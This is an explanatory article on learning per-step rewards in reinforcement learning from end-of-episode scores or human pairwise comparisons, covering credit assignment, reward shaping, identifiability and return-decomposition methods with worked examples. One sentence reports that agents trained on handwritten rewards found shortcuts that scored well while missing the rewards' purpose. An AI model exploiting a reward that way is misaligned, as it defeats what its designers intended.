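# Learning step-by-step rewards from end-of-episode scores, compared with learning them from human comparisons

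## Learning when only the final score is seen

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, using numerical rewards. In the standard version, a reward follows every decision. In many real tasks, the only reward comes at the end, such as a win or loss in a game, or a user's four-star rating of a whole conversation. The program then has a full record of its decisions but only one number for all of them, and nothing to show which decisions earned it.

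One approach is to estimate a reward for each step and then train on the estimates. The same hidden step rewards can be estimated from the scores of complete runs or from human judgements about which of two runs was better.

### The basic terms

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent is in a state, such as a board position or a set of sensor readings, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, often with some randomness. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each action in every state.

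An episode, or trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run. The number of steps in it is the horizon, H. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a chatbot conversation as an example of an episode whose length is not known in advance, because it depends on both the chatbot and the user.

Each pair of a state s and an action a has a step reward, r(s, a). The return of an episode τ is the total:

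$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h)$$

Many algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay, so that the agent prefers to reach its goal sooner. With a factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from fifteen steps away and 0.84 from seventeen. For episodes of a known, fixed length, the factor can be 1, and the formula above leaves it out.

The value function gives the return the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows its policy. The Q-value is the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action in that state and then follows the policy. The advantage is the Q-value minus the value, and it measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

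Reward and value are easy to confuse, and the difference matters when only the final score is seen. When a robot is scored on how far it runs, every step adds some metres, but the final score gives only the total. In chess, only the last move earns a reward. A strong move in the middle of the game has a reward of zero but a high Q-value, because it raises the chance of winning. So "the reward for each step" can mean either a real quantity that nobody recorded or a share of the final result that an algorithm assigns to the steps that produced it.

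### Why one late number teaches slowly

Working out which steps caused a good or bad result is called credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, who pointed out in 1961 that each eventual success involves a vast number of internal decisions. The survey distinguishes it from exploration, the problem of reaching a success in the first place. Suppose an agent must pick up a key and, much later, open a door with a reward behind it. It first succeeds by luck. Credit assignment is the problem of learning from that run that the key mattered, and it remains hard even when the data contain plenty of successes.

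Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, updates its estimates after every single step. It moves the value of the current state towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and η is the step size, the fraction of the gap that each update closes. If only the last step carries a reward, the first episode changes only the last estimate. *Reinforcement Learning* works through a case with three cells in a column and a reward of 1 for stepping off the bottom, using a discount of 0.9 and a version of the method that estimates Q-values. After the first episode, moving down has a Q-value of 1 in the bottom cell and 0 in the other two. The second episode raises the middle cell's value to 0.9 and the third raises the top cell's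 to 0.81, so the effect of the reward moves back one cell per episode.

That example uses a step size of 1, so each update overwrites the old estimate. Noisy rewards and transitions require much smaller steps. With a step size of 0.1, the same three episodes would leave the top cell at 0.00081, a thousandth of its correct value, because the signal shrinks by nine tenths at every cell. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which introduced return decomposition for delayed rewards, proves more generally that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its errors grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay.

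These errors are a bias that arises because the target of each update includes the agent's own estimate of the next state's value, which starts out wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that, in return, the target has low variance from the start because it depends on only one random reward and one random transition, and that the bias shrinks as the estimates improve.

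Monte Carlo methods make the opposite tradeoff. They wait until the episode ends and use the return that followed each state as the target for that state. These targets are unbiased because a state's value is defined as the average of those returns. But each return also includes all the randomness in the rest of the episode. Suppose an early action is worth exactly 1 more than its alternative, and is followed by 100 steps that each give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Those later rewards alone give the total a standard deviation of 5, so the agent needs about 200 episodes with each action for the difference of 1 to equal two standard errors. If the agent could see the early step's reward directly, one try of each action would be enough. Doubling the number of random steps would double the number of episodes needed.

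Arjona-Medina and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a person who repairs and sells pocket watches and wants to know whether a particular brand is worth repairing. The profit on each watch depends on the repair, but also on the cost of delivery, which rises when bad weather causes delays. The average profit therefore includes the effect of the weather as well as that of the repair.

An algorithm can compromise between the two methods by adding up the rewards of several steps before using an estimate for the rest, or by blending all such look-aheads with a weight λ, where 0 gives one-step temporal-difference learning and 1 gives Monte Carlo. Both approaches carry a late reward back to earlier steps faster than the one-step method does, but with more variance. Sutton's original demonstration favoured the one-step method, which converged faster than Monte Carlo on less data, but his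 test was a random walk over five states, so rewards had to be carried back through only a few states.

Most of these methods also treat closeness in time as a sign of responsibility, as Pignatelli and colleagues point out. No setting of λ removes this problem. In the key-and-door example, the steps just before the door get the most credit, even though the agent may have picked up the key hundreds of steps earlier.

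In language models, the delay between an action and the final reward can be very long. A model's answer is an episode in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and each action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for such models, puts the length of an answer at about 500 tokens for school-level mathematics and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Episodes are longer still when models act as agents, calling tools over many turns. In one set-up for software engineering tasks, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Several common training methods use the single reward at the end to give every token the same credit. Zhang finds that this works roughly for shorter answers. In a long agent run that fails, however, one wrong tool call on turn 3 gets the same penalty as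 the dozens of correct actions after it.

### Where only a total exists

Sometimes the step rewards are missing because nothing could have measured them. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) mentions a program that designs a molecule by modifying it piece by piece. The property of interest belongs to the finished molecule, so it can only be tested after the last edit. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) adds medical records that show whether the patient recovered, and attempts at a mathematical proof that are marked as accepted or not. In both of these cases, the dataset records one outcome for a sequence of many decisions.

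In other cases, step scores would be possible but impractical to collect. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) gives two examples. A person could score every moment of a self-driving car's trip, but might refuse such tedious work or do it too slowly to be useful. Users who have to rate every stage of a multi-stage interface lose patience and start to rate it lower, so asking for the ratings distorts them. The same could happen if a chatbot asked for a rating after every sentence. A single rating at the end is much less annoying.

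Engineers often write the step rewards by hand, with mixed results. Ren and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which handwritten rewards produced unwanted behaviour because the agent found a shortcut that scored well on the formula but missed its purpose. This is a large part of the case for learning the step rewards from outcomes instead. The policy then trains on this learned stand-in, called a proxy reward.

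### Scores and comparisons

The simpler kind of label is a score for one episode. In the version that Efroni and colleagues study, the learner sees only the episode's states and actions and the sum of its rewards. Ren and Xie require the score to be right only on average, so two raters can give the same episode a 3 and a 4 without violating the model's assumptions. One episode's sum is generally not enough to recover its step rewards, so return decomposition uses many episodes at once and looks for step rewards whose sums come close to all the recorded scores, usually by least squares.

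This assumes that the score is a sum, or close to one. Ren and colleagues give examples where that is natural, such as the distance a robot runs, the time a journey takes, and the number of products a factory makes in an hour. It is less natural for a proof, where a single false step can invalidate the whole proof.

The other kind of label is a comparison. A person looks at two episodes and picks the better one, and never has to decide what a 7 out of 10 means. To connect such choices to rewards, researchers need some account of how people choose, and the usual one comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The Bradley–Terry model makes the chance of preferring episode τ to episode τ′ a logistic function of the difference between their returns:

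$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau) - R(\tau'))}}$$

Under this model, people choose between two episodes with equal returns half the time each way. They choose the better episode 73% of the time if its return is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. The model therefore allows for human error, which is most likely when the returns are close. Training a reward model on comparisons means finding step rewards that make the observed choices likely under this formula.

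### A small example

A toy case is enough to try these ideas on. There are three kinds of step, A, B and C, each standing for one particular state and action, and every episode has two steps. The agent has produced three episodes:

| Episode | Return |
|---|---|
| A then B | 3 |
| A then C | 1 |
| B then C | 2 |

The hidden step rewards are A = 1, B = 2 and C = 0. A learner that works from scores is given the table but not these three numbers, while one that works from comparisons is given only people's choices between pairs of episodes, without the returns. If those people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, they prefer "A then B" to "A then C" 88% of the time. They prefer "A then B" to "B then C" 73% of the time, and the same is true of "B then C" over "A then C".

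If step A earns a reward of 1 and step C earns 0, the episode "A then C" has a return of 1. A method that credits both steps with the full return gives C a point it did not earn. This mistake can't be detected from that episode alone, because other rewards, such as A = 0 and C = 1 or A = 5 and C = −4, also add up to 1.

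## What a total or a comparison can reveal about single steps

Even when a score is the sum of the step rewards, as return decomposition assumes, different sets of step rewards can produce the same scores, or the same choices between episodes. No fitting method can then identify the true set. This is a problem only if some of the sets lead to a different best policy.

### Scores as equations

Each score gives one equation in the unknown step rewards. Efroni and colleagues write it by counting how often the episode visited each state and action, multiplying each count by the matching reward, and adding up the results. For the three episodes in the small example, the equations are:

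$$A + B = 3, \qquad A + C = 1, \qquad B + C = 2$$

Suppose A, B and C are the rewards for three steps, and the scores from three episodes give A + B = 3, A + C = 1 and B + C = 2. Adding these equations and halving the result gives A + B + C = 3. Subtracting each equation from this one gives C = 0, B = 2 and A = 1, so the three scores determine all three rewards. If the rewards were random, the equations would hold only on average, and the learner would need more episodes.

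Now remove the last episode. The other two scores fit any rewards of the form

$$A = 1 + t, \qquad B = 2 - t, \qquad C = -t$$

where t can be any number. Whether this matters depends on what the agent can do. Suppose A, B and C are three actions open to it at each of its two turns. The best policy takes B twice, for a return of 4. But with t = 1 the rewards become A = 2, B = 1 and C = −1, and taking A twice looks best. That policy has a predicted return of 4 and a real one of 2. The same mistake happens for every t above ½, and each time the fit to the two recorded scores is perfect.

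However many times the learner repeats the same two episodes, it gets the same two equations. To find t, it needs an episode with a different mix of steps. For example, "B then C" has a return of 2 − 2t, so a score of 2 means t is 0. A score for "B then B" would also determine t.

Suppose instead that two sets of step rewards give the same return for every episode the agent could run. A policy's expected return is the average return of the episodes it produces, so every policy has the same expected return under both sets, and the same policy is best. Ambiguity about the step rewards can therefore lead the learner to a worse policy only if some possible episodes have not been scored.

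### Moving reward between steps

This harmless kind of ambiguity is common. In the task with the key and the door, the return is 1 if the agent opens the door and 0 if it doesn't. One set of step rewards gives 1 for opening the door and 0 for picking up the key. Another gives 1 for picking up the key and 0 for opening the door, and takes the point back if the agent drops the key or the episode ends with the door still shut. Every episode has the same return under both.

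The second set is an example of potential-based shaping. To construct one, choose a number Φ(s), the potential, for every state, and add the change in potential to each step reward:

$$r'(s_h, a_h) = r(s_h, a_h) + \Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)$$

In the example, the potential is 1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including after the episode has ended. When the step rewards are added up, each potential in the middle of the episode appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

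$$R'(\tau) = R(\tau) + \Phi(s_{H+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

where the last state, s with index H + 1, is the one in which the episode ends. If the potential is zero at the start and at the end, the return does not change. With a discount factor γ, the added term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and the same cancellation happens.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this kind of shaping and proved that it preserves the best policy. It lowers the Q-value of every action in a given state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the advantages don't change. They also proved that no other kind of addition preserves the best policy in every environment.

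The best policy stays the best even if the potential at the start is not zero, because a non-zero value shifts the return of every episode from that start by the same amount, whatever the agent does. The potential at the end can change which policy is best, because the agent's actions determine where the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits, one with a reward of 100 and the other with none. If the potential is 10 at the first exit and 1,000 at the second, then with little discounting the agent gets about 110 for the first and 1,000 for the second, and learns to take the wrong one. He recommends setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including where a time limit cuts it off. A learner that fits returns is partly protected from this error, since a potential of 1,000 at the second exit would make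 the predicted return of every episode ending there 1,000 too high.

Some of the equivalent sets of rewards are much easier to learn from than others. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, consider the case where the potential of each state is its value under the best policy. The best action then earns zero and every other action earns less, so the agent can recognise a mistake immediately instead of waiting for the end of the episode. When they tested this on a 25-by-25 grid, the agent's initial Q-values still mattered. Starting from 0, it learned quickly, but starting from 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps.

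### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which changes to the step rewards leave various kinds of data unchanged. They assume unlimited data, a finite number of states and a discount factor below 1. They treat a finished episode as staying in its final state forever with zero reward. A fragment is a run of consecutive steps of any length. Noisy comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, and noiseless comparisons always favour the higher return.

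| Data | Changes to the step rewards that leave the data the same | Can they change the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Returns of full episodes | Shaping with zero potential at the start and end; any change to unreachable steps | No |
| Returns of fragments | Any change to impossible steps | No |
| Noisy comparisons of full episodes | Shaping with the same potential in every start state and zero at the end; any change to unreachable steps | No |
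| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Any change to impossible steps | No |
| Noiseless comparisons of full episodes | All the changes listed for noisy comparisons of full episodes; multiplying all rewards by a positive number; in some environments, further changes | Yes, in some environments |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Any change to impossible steps; multiplying all rewards by a positive number; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the step rewards and keeps zeros at zero | Yes, in some environments |

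An impossible step is one the environment never produces, such as walking through a wall. Unreachable steps include impossible steps and any step that starts from a state the agent can never get to. The rewards for unreachable steps make no difference until someone uses the learned reward in a new environment where the agent can take those steps. Skalse and colleagues point out that nothing can then guarantee good behaviour.

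The first row is consistent with the small example, where three scores fixed every reward. A, B and C all begin in the start state, whose potential has to be zero, so no shaping is possible in that example.

Returns of fragments contain the most information, because a fragment can be a single step, and the return of a single step is its reward. But anyone who could score single steps would not need return decomposition.

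Counterintuitively, noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the frequency of judges' mistakes reveals how far apart the two returns are, whereas comparisons without mistakes reveal only which return is higher. This advantage depends on people's mistakes following the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not provide it.

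When outcomes depend on chance, knowing how they rank is not enough to determine which action is better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble averages 0.5 and is the better choice. If a win is worth 9, the gamble averages −0.5 and the safe action is better. A judge who always prefers the higher return ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the two cases produce identical data.

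Noisy comparisons can distinguish the two cases in principle, but the difference is hard to detect. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person shown a win and the safe outcome picks the safe one about once in 60,000 times if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,000 times if it is worth 9. Measuring that difference would take tens of thousands of judgements on this one pair. The "No" entries in the table assume unlimited data, so they may not hold for a real dataset.

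Knox and colleagues saw this happen in simulations with 3,000 comparisons for each of ten small grid worlds. A safe exit gave a reward of 50, and a risky one gave either 1,000 or −50 with equal probability, which made the risky exit far better on average. Rewards fitted to the comparisons did not lead to a nearly optimal policy in any of the ten worlds, whether or not the comparisons were noisy. A win gave 950 more than the safe exit, a gap so large that noisy judges rarely made mistakes and behaved like perfect ones. When the risky exit gave 100 or −1,000 instead, so that the safe exit was better, noisy comparisons led to good policies in all ten worlds and noiseless ones in none.

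Even when nothing is random, noiseless comparisons can fail if people only compare clips of one fixed length. Suppose leaving a room directly carries a penalty of 10, while a detour takes two steps with a penalty of either 4 each or 6 each. Someone comparing single steps will prefer a detour step to the direct exit in both cases. But the whole detour carries a penalty of 8 in the first case and 12 in the second, so it is worth taking only in the first. Knox and colleagues describe how to build a similar example for clips of any fixed length.

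### The shared constant

Researchers usually ask people to compare clips of equal length. This creates another ambiguity, even when the choices are noisy. In the small example, comparing "A then B" with "A then C" gives B − C = 2, because people prefer the first 88% of the time. Comparing "A then B" with "B then C" gives A − C = 1. The remaining comparison adds nothing new, since B − A = 1 follows from the other two. The comparisons therefore fit any rewards of the form

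$$A = 1 + c, \qquad B = 2 + c, \qquad C = c$$

where c can be any number. Every episode's return goes up by 2c, and this cancels out whenever someone compares two of them.

Missing comparisons cause further gaps, just as missing scores do. The first comparison alone gives B − C = 2 and no information about A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes more generally that the Bradley–Terry model can recover differences in reward only where the recorded comparisons cover them.

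If every episode has two steps, the constant doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy's expected return changes by the same 2c. But suppose the agent has to take one step and may then stop. Under the original rewards, a second B adds 2 to the return, so the best policy still takes B twice. With c = −3, the rewards become A = −2, B = −1 and C = −3. One B now gives a return of −1 and two give −2, so a policy trained on these rewards stops after one step. The same happens for every c below −2.

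A constant that is too high causes the opposite mistake. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid world where the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes it +1 per step, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons between clips of equal length would be the same in both versions.

For episodes of fixed length, adding a constant c to each step's reward is a form of potential-based shaping, in which the potential is −c times the number of steps left. Shaping's guarantee would extend to early stopping if the agent also received the change in potential when it stopped. In the example with c = −3, stopping with one turn left takes the potential from 3 to 0, so the agent would receive −3 for stopping. Its return would be −4 if it stopped after one B and −2 if it went on, so it would correctly go on. Adding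 the constant only to the steps leaves out this final change in potential. Müller and Kudenko make the same point about discounted tasks, where a constant shift is equivalent to giving every state except the end states the same potential.

Comparing episodes of unequal length determines the constant c. The returns of "B then B" and a single B differ by 2 + c. With the true rewards, people choose the longer episode 88% of the time, but c = −3 would predict 27%. Skalse and colleagues' results for fragments rely on such comparisons. They even allow a single step to be compared with an empty fragment, which reveals that step's reward directly. One reliable score would also be enough, since "A then B" has a return of 3 + 2c and a recorded score of 3, so c must be 0.

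Knox and colleagues tested how much this matters with workers recruited online, who compared three-step clips from a delivery game. Each move usually lost 1 or 2 points, reaching the destination gained 50 and running into a sheep lost 50. Some of the 1,812 comparisons included clips in which the episode ended early, and the researchers gave the leftover steps a reward of zero. With these comparisons included, even a tenth of the data was enough to learn a nearly optimal policy. Without them, the learned policy scored −12.7 on a scale where random actions score 0 and the best policy scores 1. When the researchers used a different model of how people choose, which a later section describes, the policy learned from the same reduced data scored 0.999.

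This remedy assumes that the people making the comparisons treat the time after an episode as worth nothing. Knox and colleagues are not sure they always do. For instance, if finishing early frees a delivery robot for another job, people may prefer a short episode because they value that extra time, which the remedy counts as zero.

Another option is to make all episodes the same length. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) did this for a different reason. It penalized a simulated robot for falling over instead of ending the episode, because the end of an episode gives the agent a hint about the task that did not come from human feedback. Knox and colleagues suspect that the shared constant partly explains why the practice is so common.

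Other researchers normalise the learned rewards, for example by making them average zero. This fixes the constant, but nothing in the comparisons supports that choice. In the small example it gives c = −1, so A has a learned reward of 0. An agent that could either take A or stop would value both equally, although A's true reward is 1.

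## Fitting step rewards by regression on the return

In the small example, three exact scores determine three step rewards. Real scores are noisy, and usually no set of step rewards matches all of them, so the learner looks for the set with the smallest errors. With N scored episodes, it minimises

$$L(\hat r) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( R(\tau_i) - \sum_{h=1}^{H} \hat r(s_h^i, a_h^i) \Big)^2$$

where r̂ is the estimated step reward. The inner sum is the predicted return of an episode, so this is ordinary least-squares regression, except that each recorded number is the total of many predictions.

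### The least-squares estimate

If the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, a formula gives the answer directly. Efroni and colleagues put the visit counts in a matrix D, with a row for each episode and a column for each pair of state and action. With the scores in a vector R, the estimate is

$$\hat r = (D^\top D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^\top R$$

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. Including λ is equivalent to adding λ times the sum of the squared step rewards to the loss. This method, called ridge regression, pulls the estimates towards zero and gives the formula an answer even when the scores alone do not determine one.

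In the small example, the rows of D are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). DᵀR is (4, 5, 3), whose entries are the total scores of the episodes containing A, B and C respectively. As λ approaches zero, the formula gives the true rewards, 1, 2 and 0. With λ = 1, it gives 0.8, 1.3 and 0.3. This distortion shrinks with more data, because DᵀD grows with every episode while λ stays the same.

The counts in D come from observed episodes, so the learner can estimate the rewards without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. As Efroni and colleagues point out, errors in its model of the environment don't distort the estimate. Noise in the scores still affects the estimate. If the step rewards vary independently between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the noise in one score can reach half the square root of H, which is 5 for an episode of 100 steps. Averaging over many episodes reduces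 the effect of this noise, but only for the combinations of steps that those episodes contain. Efroni and colleagues' guarantee is likewise tight only for combinations that occur often in the data.

For a robot or a video game, where a table is impractical, a neural network takes the state and action as input and outputs the step reward. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce the same squared error.

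### More unknowns than scores

Ren and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because there are far fewer scores than steps. Their main experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard tasks have robots run, hop or swim. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so their store of a million past steps may contain only 1,000 scores. On HalfCheetah, a task in which a two-dimensional robot runs forward, a network of the size they used has about 72,000 adjustable weights.

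A robot's state is also a list of real numbers, which almost never repeats exactly. In a table, each step would then appear in only one equation, and any way of dividing an episode's return among its steps would fit the scores perfectly. One perfect fit gives the whole return to the last step and nothing to the others, which is the delayed reward the learner started with. A loss of zero is therefore no evidence that the step rewards are useful. Unlike a table, a network tends to give similar rewards to similar steps, which allows it to learn from comparing episodes. But with 72,000 weights and 1,000 scores, very different step rewards can still fit the data.

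Something other than the scores has to decide between them. A very small λ selects the fit with the smallest sum of squares. If the learner has seen only the first two episodes of the small example, the rewards that fit are again A = 1 + t, B = 2 − t and C = −t. The sum of their squares is smallest when t = ⅓:

$$A = \tfrac{4}{3}, \qquad B = \tfrac{5}{3}, \qquad C = -\tfrac{1}{3}$$

An agent trained on these rewards takes B twice. This happens to be the best policy, but the fit would have been the same if the true rewards had been those with t = 1, and then taking B twice would have been a mistake.

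When no step ever repeats, dividing each return equally among the steps of its episode gives the smallest sum of squared step rewards of any split. This simple rule is also a strong method on its own.

### Sharing the return equally

In *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) set the reward for a state-action pair to the average return of all past episodes that contain it. This amounts to sharing each return equally among the steps of its episode, then averaging the shares each state-action pair has received. Their method, iterative relative credit refinement (IRCR), needs no reward network.

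In the small example, A occurs in episodes with returns of 3 and 1, which average 2. Dividing that average by the episode length gives A a reward of 1. The same calculation gives 1.25 for B and 0.75 for C.

| Step | True reward | Least squares, all three episodes | Least squares, first two episodes | Equal shares, all three episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
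| C | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.75 |

Equal sharing puts the steps in the right order, but the gaps between them are a quarter of their true size because each step gets part of the credit for the other steps in its episodes. The rewards also don't add up to the scores. For example, the predicted return of "A then B" is 2.25, not 3. Collecting more episodes of the same three kinds would not help, since the error does not come from noise. Least squares avoids this error by comparing episodes. Replacing B with C after A lowers the score by 2, so B must be worth 2 more than C.

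With less balanced data, even the order of the estimated rewards can be wrong. If the learner has seen only "A then C" and "B then C", equal sharing gives A = 0.5, B = 1 and C = 0.75. C gets a higher estimate than A only because one of its episodes contained B.

Gangwani and colleagues rely on repetition to correct such errors. The agent trains on the current rewards, collects new episodes with the improved policy, and updates the averages. They compare this to the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples a group of policies and centres the next group on the best of them, but they leave a proof of convergence to future work. In one demonstration, an agent walked for 150 steps on a 50-by-50 grid, and its score depended only on its final distance from the goal. After 15,000 episodes, the learned rewards were reasonable along the diagonal from the start to the goal but still imprecise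 in the other two corners, which the agent did not need to visit.

In practice, the method rescales the returns so that the lowest so far is 0 and the highest is 1. On continuous tasks, it labels every stored step with the rescaled return of its episode, and the network that estimates Q-values does the averaging. Since these rewards are never negative, they can discourage an agent from ending an episode early, which is also the effect of a shared constant that is too high.

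The crude rule of equal shares nonetheless worked well on the MuJoCo tasks. Gangwani and colleagues gave the robot its whole return at the last step and no reward before then. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that learns Q-values from one-step updates, learned nothing useful from this delayed reward. With equal shares, it learned faster than every alternative they compared it with, over five runs per task. One alternative was regression on the return with a Transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. However, the regression results came from another group's experiments and were missing for three of the tasks.

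*Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) later reported poor results from equal sharing on four MuJoCo tasks. Its experiments used a different training algorithm, TD3, so how well equal sharing works may depend on the algorithm.

### Randomized return decomposition

Ordinary regression has a practical drawback on long tasks. To compare one score with its prediction, the program has to run the reward network on every step of the episode. Ren and colleagues avoid this by estimating the predicted return from a random sample of steps. Their method, randomized return decomposition, works as follows:

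1. Run the current policy for one episode, and store its steps and its return.
2. Pick a few stored episodes at random.
3. From each of them, pick K different steps at random, which need not be consecutive.
4. Average the network's rewards for those K steps and multiply by the length of the episode.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and the recorded return.
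6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several times, train the policy on the network's rewards, and return to step 1.

For an episode of H steps, the loss is

$$L_K(\hat r) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big( R(\tau) - \frac{H}{K} \sum_{h \in I} \hat r(s_h, a_h) \Big)^2\Big]$$

where I is the random set of K steps and the average is over episodes and random sets. The main experiments used K = 64 and four episodes at a time, so each update needed 256 evaluations of the network where four full episodes would have needed 4,000.

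The sampling also changes which rewards the network learns. The estimate of the predicted return is correct on average, but it varies with the steps that happen to be in the sample. The average squared error of such an estimate is the squared error of its average plus its variance. Ren and colleagues use this fact to prove that

$$L_K(\hat r) = L(\hat r) + \mathbb{E}\big[ H^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}_\tau(\hat r) \cdot w_K \big], \qquad w_K = \frac{1}{K}\Big(1 - \frac{K-1}{H-1}\Big)$$

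Here L is the ordinary regression loss, averaged over episodes instead of summed, and Var is the variance of the predicted rewards within one episode. The second term penalizes uneven rewards. For H = 1,000, its weight is 1 when K = 1, about 0.015 when K = 64, and 0 when K = 1,000.

The penalty can be large even with a weight of 0.015, because the weight multiplies H², which is a million. If the predicted rewards in an episode have a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is about 146, which is about as much as an error of 12 in the episode's predicted return would add to the loss.

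At one extreme, K = H, the method is ordinary regression. At the other, K = 1, the network has to predict the whole return from a single step. If all episodes have the same length, the best it can do is to output the average return of the episodes containing that step, divided by H. This is equal sharing. The small example shows what happens in between. Minimising the regression loss plus the penalty, with any weight w, gives

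$$A = 1, \qquad B = 1 + \frac{1}{1+3w}, \qquad C = 1 - \frac{1}{1+3w}$$

These are the true rewards when w = 0 and the equal shares (1, 1.25 and 0.75) when w = 1. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes the method as a trade-off between the complexity of the decomposition and the accuracy of the estimate.

When several sets of rewards fit the data perfectly, the variance penalty also helps determine which one is learned, and the result differs from that of ridge regression. If the learner has seen only the first two episodes, a very small variance penalty gives t = 0, which happens to produce the true rewards, while a very small λ gives t = ⅓. The variance penalty favours rewards that are similar within an episode, whereas ridge regression favours rewards close to zero. Neither preference comes from the scores, so which one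 works better depends on the task.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on the MuJoCo tasks with delayed rewards, with 30 runs for each. They compared it with four alternatives:

- IRCR, which shares the return equally.
- RUDDER, which credits each step with the change in the predicted return.
- GASIL, which trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's best past episodes from its current behaviour and uses the classifier's output as the reward.
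- LIRPG, which learns an additional reward and adjusts it according to how much it improves the real return.

Randomized return decomposition generally learned faster than all four and ended with better policies. The tasks suit this method because each delayed return is a sum of step rewards that the researchers hid.

To isolate the effect of the penalty, Ren and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the variance from the same sample and subtracts it from the loss. This version still takes little compute, but on average it minimises the ordinary regression loss. It fit the scores more faithfully but produced a worse policy on most tasks, as one might expect when many different fits are possible. They suggest a second explanation, that the penalty makes the training updates less noisy. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

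A second experiment varied K from 1 to 128 while keeping the total at 256 steps per update, so a larger K meant fewer episodes. Larger values generally did better, but in most tasks, raising K above 64 helped little. HalfCheetah was the exception and continued to improve. Its episodes never end early, so they are the longest on average, and a sample of a given size represents the whole episode less accurately. Together, the two experiments suggest that a small penalty works better than a large one or none.

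### Limiting what the reward can depend on

Another way to deal with too many unknowns is to remove some of them. Suppose we know that each step's reward in the small example is proportional to the distance covered, and that A covers 1 metre, B covers 2 and C covers none. The only unknown is then the reward per metre. A single score of 3 for "A then B" sets it to 1, so the rewards are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C.

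A wrong restriction causes errors that more data cannot fix. For example, if the learner can only tell whether a step is C, it has to give A and B the same reward. The best fit to all three scores is then A = B = 1.5 and C = 0, even though B is better than A.

*Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces generative return decomposition, a method that learns from data which variables affect the reward. It attaches an on–off switch to each state and action variable, and the reward network receives only the variables whose switches are on. During training, the method learns the probability that each switch is on. It minimises the squared error on the return plus a penalty that pushes the switches towards off. It also learns which state variables influence which others at the next step, and gives the policy only those that affect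 the reward, either directly or through later states.

One example is Ant, a four-legged robot whose state has 111 numbers, 84 of which play no part in the task. The learned model connected the reward to all eight action variables, which is correct because the true reward penalizes effort on each of them. The model also learned false connections between some of the unused state variables, but these did not affect the policy because the reward did not depend on those variables.

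The method did better than randomized return decomposition and IRCR on all eight MuJoCo tasks, with five runs per task. On HalfCheetah it reached a return of about 15,000, compared with 12,500 for the best alternative, and on Ant about 6,500, compared with 6,000. Part of this improvement comes from giving the policy only the selected variables. When Zhang and colleagues gave it the full state instead, it did worse on every task. The selection also explains why adding random noise to Ant's unused variables harmed the other methods' policies but not theirs.

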